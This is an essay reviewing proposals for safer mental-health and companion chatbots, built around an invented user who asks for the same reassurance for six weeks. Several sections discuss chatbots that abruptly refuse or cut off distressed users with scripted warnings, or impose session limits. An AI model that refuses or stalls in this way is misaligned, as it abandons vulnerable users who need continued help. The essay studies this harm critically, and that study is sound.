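Fixed rules are riskiest for people who are seriously ill. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a man with paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after him. Advice to contact the police or go into hiding would suit someone a cartel was really chasing, but it could strengthen this man's delusion. A psychiatrist might acknowledge his fear, gently question the belief or change the subject, depending on his state and how much he trusts the psychiatrist, so no single required reply would always be right.

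Garcia and colleagues therefore propose certifying a chatbot for a particular use with a particular group of patients, in four stages:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a pilot in a low-risk setting, such as cognitive behavioural support for mild depression, and keep records of the conversations.
2. The chatbot moves to a neighbouring group, such as people with both depression and anxiety, only after separate testing.
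3. Wider use begins, but only for the uses and groups already tested.
4. Monitoring continues, and a major model update or new evidence of harm can lead regulators or clinicians to withdraw approval.

This is the most developed account of when a rule or product should be withdrawn. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that companies and policymakers may find the approach slow, but argue that premature use could damage trust in medicine.

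Staged certification suits a specialised psychiatric chatbot better than a general assistant like ChatGPT, which often can't distinguish a patient asking about a cartel from a novelist asking the same question. A company that made major updates every month would also need to have its assistant re-evaluated almost continuously.

### A separate domain of safety

In *Psychological Alignment as a Distinct Safety Domain*, the clinical psychologist Wallace calls for a new branch of AI safety. He considers a system psychologically aligned when it serves a specific person's psychological needs as they change over time. A reply that helps someone in the worst weeks of a depression may be wrong for the same person six months later.

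Wallace objects to training mental health chatbots on the preferences of ordinary raters, which he likens to asking non-swimmers to judge competitive diving. He proposes that clinicians judge replies by whether they suit a given condition, and that the developer track how users fare over time. He also wants a list of contraindications, meaning responses to avoid with particular conditions, such as automatic reassurance for someone whose anxiety persists because they keep seeking reassurance.

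A separate domain could have its own tests and staff, which would make the subject harder to neglect. But Wallace is arguing as a clinician, without a trial to support him. The clinicians who rated OpenAI's replies disagreed on roughly one in four, so they might disagree about the list too. The chatbot would also need a way to determine which condition a user had, and Wallace concedes that current systems lack a lasting hypothesis about what is driving a person's distress. He would limit their use to people with mild, stable problems.

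### Clinicians and ethicists on the development team

In the dissertation *From Pixels to Principles*, Boch (2025) argues that leading ethics frameworks often lack detail about how technology affects users' thinking, emotions and relationships. Boch calls for ongoing collaboration between psychologists and ethicists, and describes both applying ethical principles to a technology and deriving guidelines from its observed psychological effects. A design requirement needs both approaches, because the observed effects show whether a rule based on the principles should be kept.

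A company could go further by putting clinicians and ethicists on the team that builds the chatbot. A clinician might point out that a user who asks the same question on 10 nights could be anxious or could have a sick child. An ethicist might ask whether users agreed to have their questions counted. They would have the most influence if they could stop an experiment, because product managers and executives usually decide what a product is optimised for, as Babu and colleagues note.

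Anthropic has in-house experts on sensitive conversations, and at OpenAI a former member of the company's advisory council now heads product policy on mental health. These arrangements come close to embedding, but neither company has published a comparison showing that its arrangement made its product safer.

### What has been tried

Knox, Vidler, Nguyen, Babu, Garcia, Wallace and their co-authors report no trial of their proposals as complete systems. The best support for any rule in the table comes from two randomised trials that tested individual components. Kirk and colleagues' results support making AI systems less needy, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results support having them validate users less. More disagreement has a drawback, since users could find the pushback from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 excessive.

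The evidence on farewells is weaker, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose whether to say goodbye. Those who parted from the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards, so a planned farewell should probably be reasonably warm.

### The same question for six weeks

Marta, the invented translator, has now asked 42 nights in a row whether a client's email means he is annoyed. The table shows how a companion app could respond. The wording and timing are illustrations, but the question about her own view comes from Nguyen and colleagues.

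| Nights | What the app may notice | What it may say | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Only what she writes that evening | "It reads as neutral to me, but I can't know his mood." | Nothing |
| 8–14 | The question keeps returning | "How does it read to you?" | It asks for her view, then gives its own |
| 15–28 | How many nights she has asked, and whether she reports that the relief fades | "You've asked about this most nights. Is asking still helping?" | It stops sending evening notifications and offers her a choice of what to do next |
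| 29–42 | Whether she mentions losing sleep, work or friends | "Shall we leave this one until morning, or would you rather ring your friend?" | It follows the plan she chose, and suggests professional help if the worry is costing her a lot |

The app should count Marta's questions across evenings only if she has agreed. It needs the dates and a short label such as "client's tone", not a permanent file of everything she has confided. It could delete the count after 60 days and should never use it to sell her anything. It should not diagnose an anxiety disorder or offer theories about her father, because it would be starting work that it is not equipped to finish.

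The app should also read each email before treating Marta's question as a habit. If the client really is angry, she needs an honest answer and perhaps help with a reply. If the messages come from a former partner who is threatening her, asking about them every night is sensible, and the app should help her find protection.

Marta can refuse the suggestions. If she does, the app keeps answering kindly and honestly, but it doesn't pretend that a fortieth answer will settle the question when the first 39 didn't. It could raise the pattern again a month later. It shouldn't suddenly refuse to answer, because therapists normally assess a patient and agree on a plan with them before asking them to stop seeking reassurance.

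Friends can be involved as soon as Marta wants them. The app should suggest a doctor or therapist, even in the second week, if she says she can't stop asking or if the worry is damaging her sleep or work. It could help her write the first message. When one woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues received such a suggestion, she replied that she couldn't afford a therapist, so the app should also be able to suggest free and low-cost services.

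If Marta mentions suicide, the app should move to crisis support that night, whatever the count is. Otherwise nobody at the company needs to read her conversations. Clinicians can check how the rule is working by reviewing a sample of conversations from users who have agreed to share them.

Before launch, testers could simulate 200 people like Marta and 200 who write every night for other reasons, such as a woman having chemotherapy who asks about a different side effect each evening. The app would fail the test if it questioned her need to ask. A trial could then randomly assign consenting users with Marta's habit to the new or usual replies. If half of those who got the usual replies were still asking every night after two months, the trial would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with the new replies.

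The trial should measure distress and contact with friends as well as the number of questions. Marta might ask less because she feels better, or because she has taken her worry to another chatbot. In the second case the company should withdraw the rule.

### When a safety rule feels like rejection

A chatbot that has been warm for an hour may suddenly produce a scripted refusal and a helpline number. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" but felt rejected and helpless when an automated warning interrupted a conversation about trauma and self-harm. The account comes from one anonymous social media post, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

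Ni and Yang propose a gradual alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, in which the chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings and explains the restriction in plain language. It then offers at least two safe options, such as writing to someone the user trusts or planning a call to a helpline. It makes clear that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault. Finally, it checks that the plan works for the user and explains how they can return.

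The accompanying checklist is specific enough for a tester to use. A reply fails if it quotes a policy code, blames the user or offers only one option. But Ni and Yang call the standard an untested hypothesis and warn that its extra steps might prolong dangerous conversations. They want randomised trials to check this. Until then, someone in immediate danger should get crisis information in the first reply, together with the kind words.

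Nguyen and colleagues would reduce abrupt interruptions by asking questions first and restricting users only when the evidence is stronger. Garcia and colleagues would look for these interruptions during supervised pilots, and Wallace could add sudden refusals to his list of contraindications. Babu and colleagues propose slower pacing and handovers, but their session limits could hurt users in the same way as a sudden refusal. The temporary timeouts that Knox and colleagues suggest for abusive users could also do this, since people in distress are sometimes abusive. Vidler and Middleweek would require notice of changes and interruptions to the service, but this does not help with a refusal in the middle of a chat.

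### Watching intimate conversations

To respond to a pattern that develops over six weeks, an app must keep some information about the conversations from that period. Nguyen and colleagues recommend telling users about this monitoring, giving them control over it and collecting as little data as possible. Babu and colleagues would let users view, edit and delete their emotional histories, with independent reviews of the company's practices. Knox and colleagues want companies to track signs of harm, such as social withdrawal, under carefully designed privacy rules.

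These aims partly conflict with other proposals. Garcia and colleagues need detailed records so that clinicians can investigate failures, but warn that constant observation may distress a paranoid patient. Vidler and Middleweek want shared history to be recoverable, and Wallace wants a developing picture of each person. Ni and Yang ask companies to disclose every point at which a safety system makes a decision, but say less about what the system should store.

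Separating the records would ease the conflict. Marta could keep her conversation history for as long as she liked, while the count of her questions would expire after 60 days. Clinicians could see full records only for people in a supervised clinical pilot who had agreed to it. Users would still have to trust the company, and some will reasonably prefer an app that doesn't monitor them.

### Treating ordinary attachment as illness

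A rule triggered by affection would trouble many people who are doing well. Nguyen and colleagues, who address this most directly, say that trust, disclosure and companionship are not signs of dysfunction, and that users should help decide when a pattern warrants a response. They are particularly concerned about people who have little company besides an AI.

Vidler and Middleweek reject the term "pseudo-intimacy" because users' feelings are real even if the chatbot has none. Babu and colleagues use the term but accept that a companion can be a helpful supplement and that ideas of healthy intimacy vary between cultures. Knox and colleagues count a relationship as harmful only if it leaves someone worse off than a realistic alternative would.

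The approaches of Wallace and of Garcia and colleagues carry more risk here because both are built around psychiatric conditions. It helps that both would judge a response by the individual's circumstances, but a healthy user of a general assistant shouldn't need a clinical assessment to express ordinary affection, such as saying good night to it. Ni and Yang limit their standard mostly to conversations that trigger a safety rule, so it would rarely apply to such affection.

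Which sign in the table a rule responds to matters more than what the relationship is called. A rule that responds when someone says they have stopped seeing friends will flag fewer people, and with better reason, than one that responds to "I love you", which will flag thousands of contented users.

### Slipping into the role of therapist

The more skilfully a chatbot handles distress, the more it may seem like a therapist. Ni and Yang point out that its relationship with the user lacks the shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability of therapy. Yet in one of their sample lines, the chatbot tells the user that when they come back, "we can keep building on what's working for you". A counsellor could say the same at the end of a session, but for someone who already relies on the chatbot too much, it is an invitation to return.

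Babu and colleagues would require clear disclaimers and have patients use chatbots to practise techniques between therapy sessions. Wallace would restrict chatbots to tasks they can do safely, and Garcia and colleagues would require each clinical use to be justified before it is approved. These measures are stronger than a disclaimer because they limit what the product does as well as how it is described.

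Nguyen and colleagues keep their detectors from making diagnoses. Knox and colleagues apply one duty from therapy to companions, suggesting that a companion that fosters dependency would fall short of a therapist's standard of care. They don't ask the companion to provide treatment. Vidler and Middleweek's framework covers psychological harm but doesn't set a boundary between companionship and therapy.

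The boundary for Marta could be fairly simple. The app would be allowed to ask what she thinks, describe a pattern she can see for herself and help her contact someone, but not to prescribe a course of treatment.

### When a good rule costs money

If the new replies work, Marta will open the app less often. A company that judges experiments by time spent will record this as a failure and might cancel the rule without checking how she is doing.

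Babu and colleagues propose independent audits and binding limits on data, and would judge products by users' social confidence and contact outside the app. Knox and colleagues suggest restricting some practices that maximise engagement, changing how companies measure staff performance, or adopting a corporate form that lets them pursue goals besides profit. Nguyen and colleagues warn against using signs of dependence to increase engagement, and want companies to disclose how they respond to such signs.

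Ni and Yang would hold companies accountable for psychological harm caused by their own safety measures. Vidler and Middleweek want regulators to make companies take more care before changing features that users are attached to. Garcia and colleagues expect commercial resistance and argue that careful expansion will earn lasting trust. That argument may not persuade a company that needs short-term revenue. Wallace appeals to the consciences of engineers, investors and clinicians.

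Audits and rules set in advance are more promising than appeals to conscience. Before starting the trial of Marta's replies, the company could publish its criteria for success and give the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on how often she comes back.
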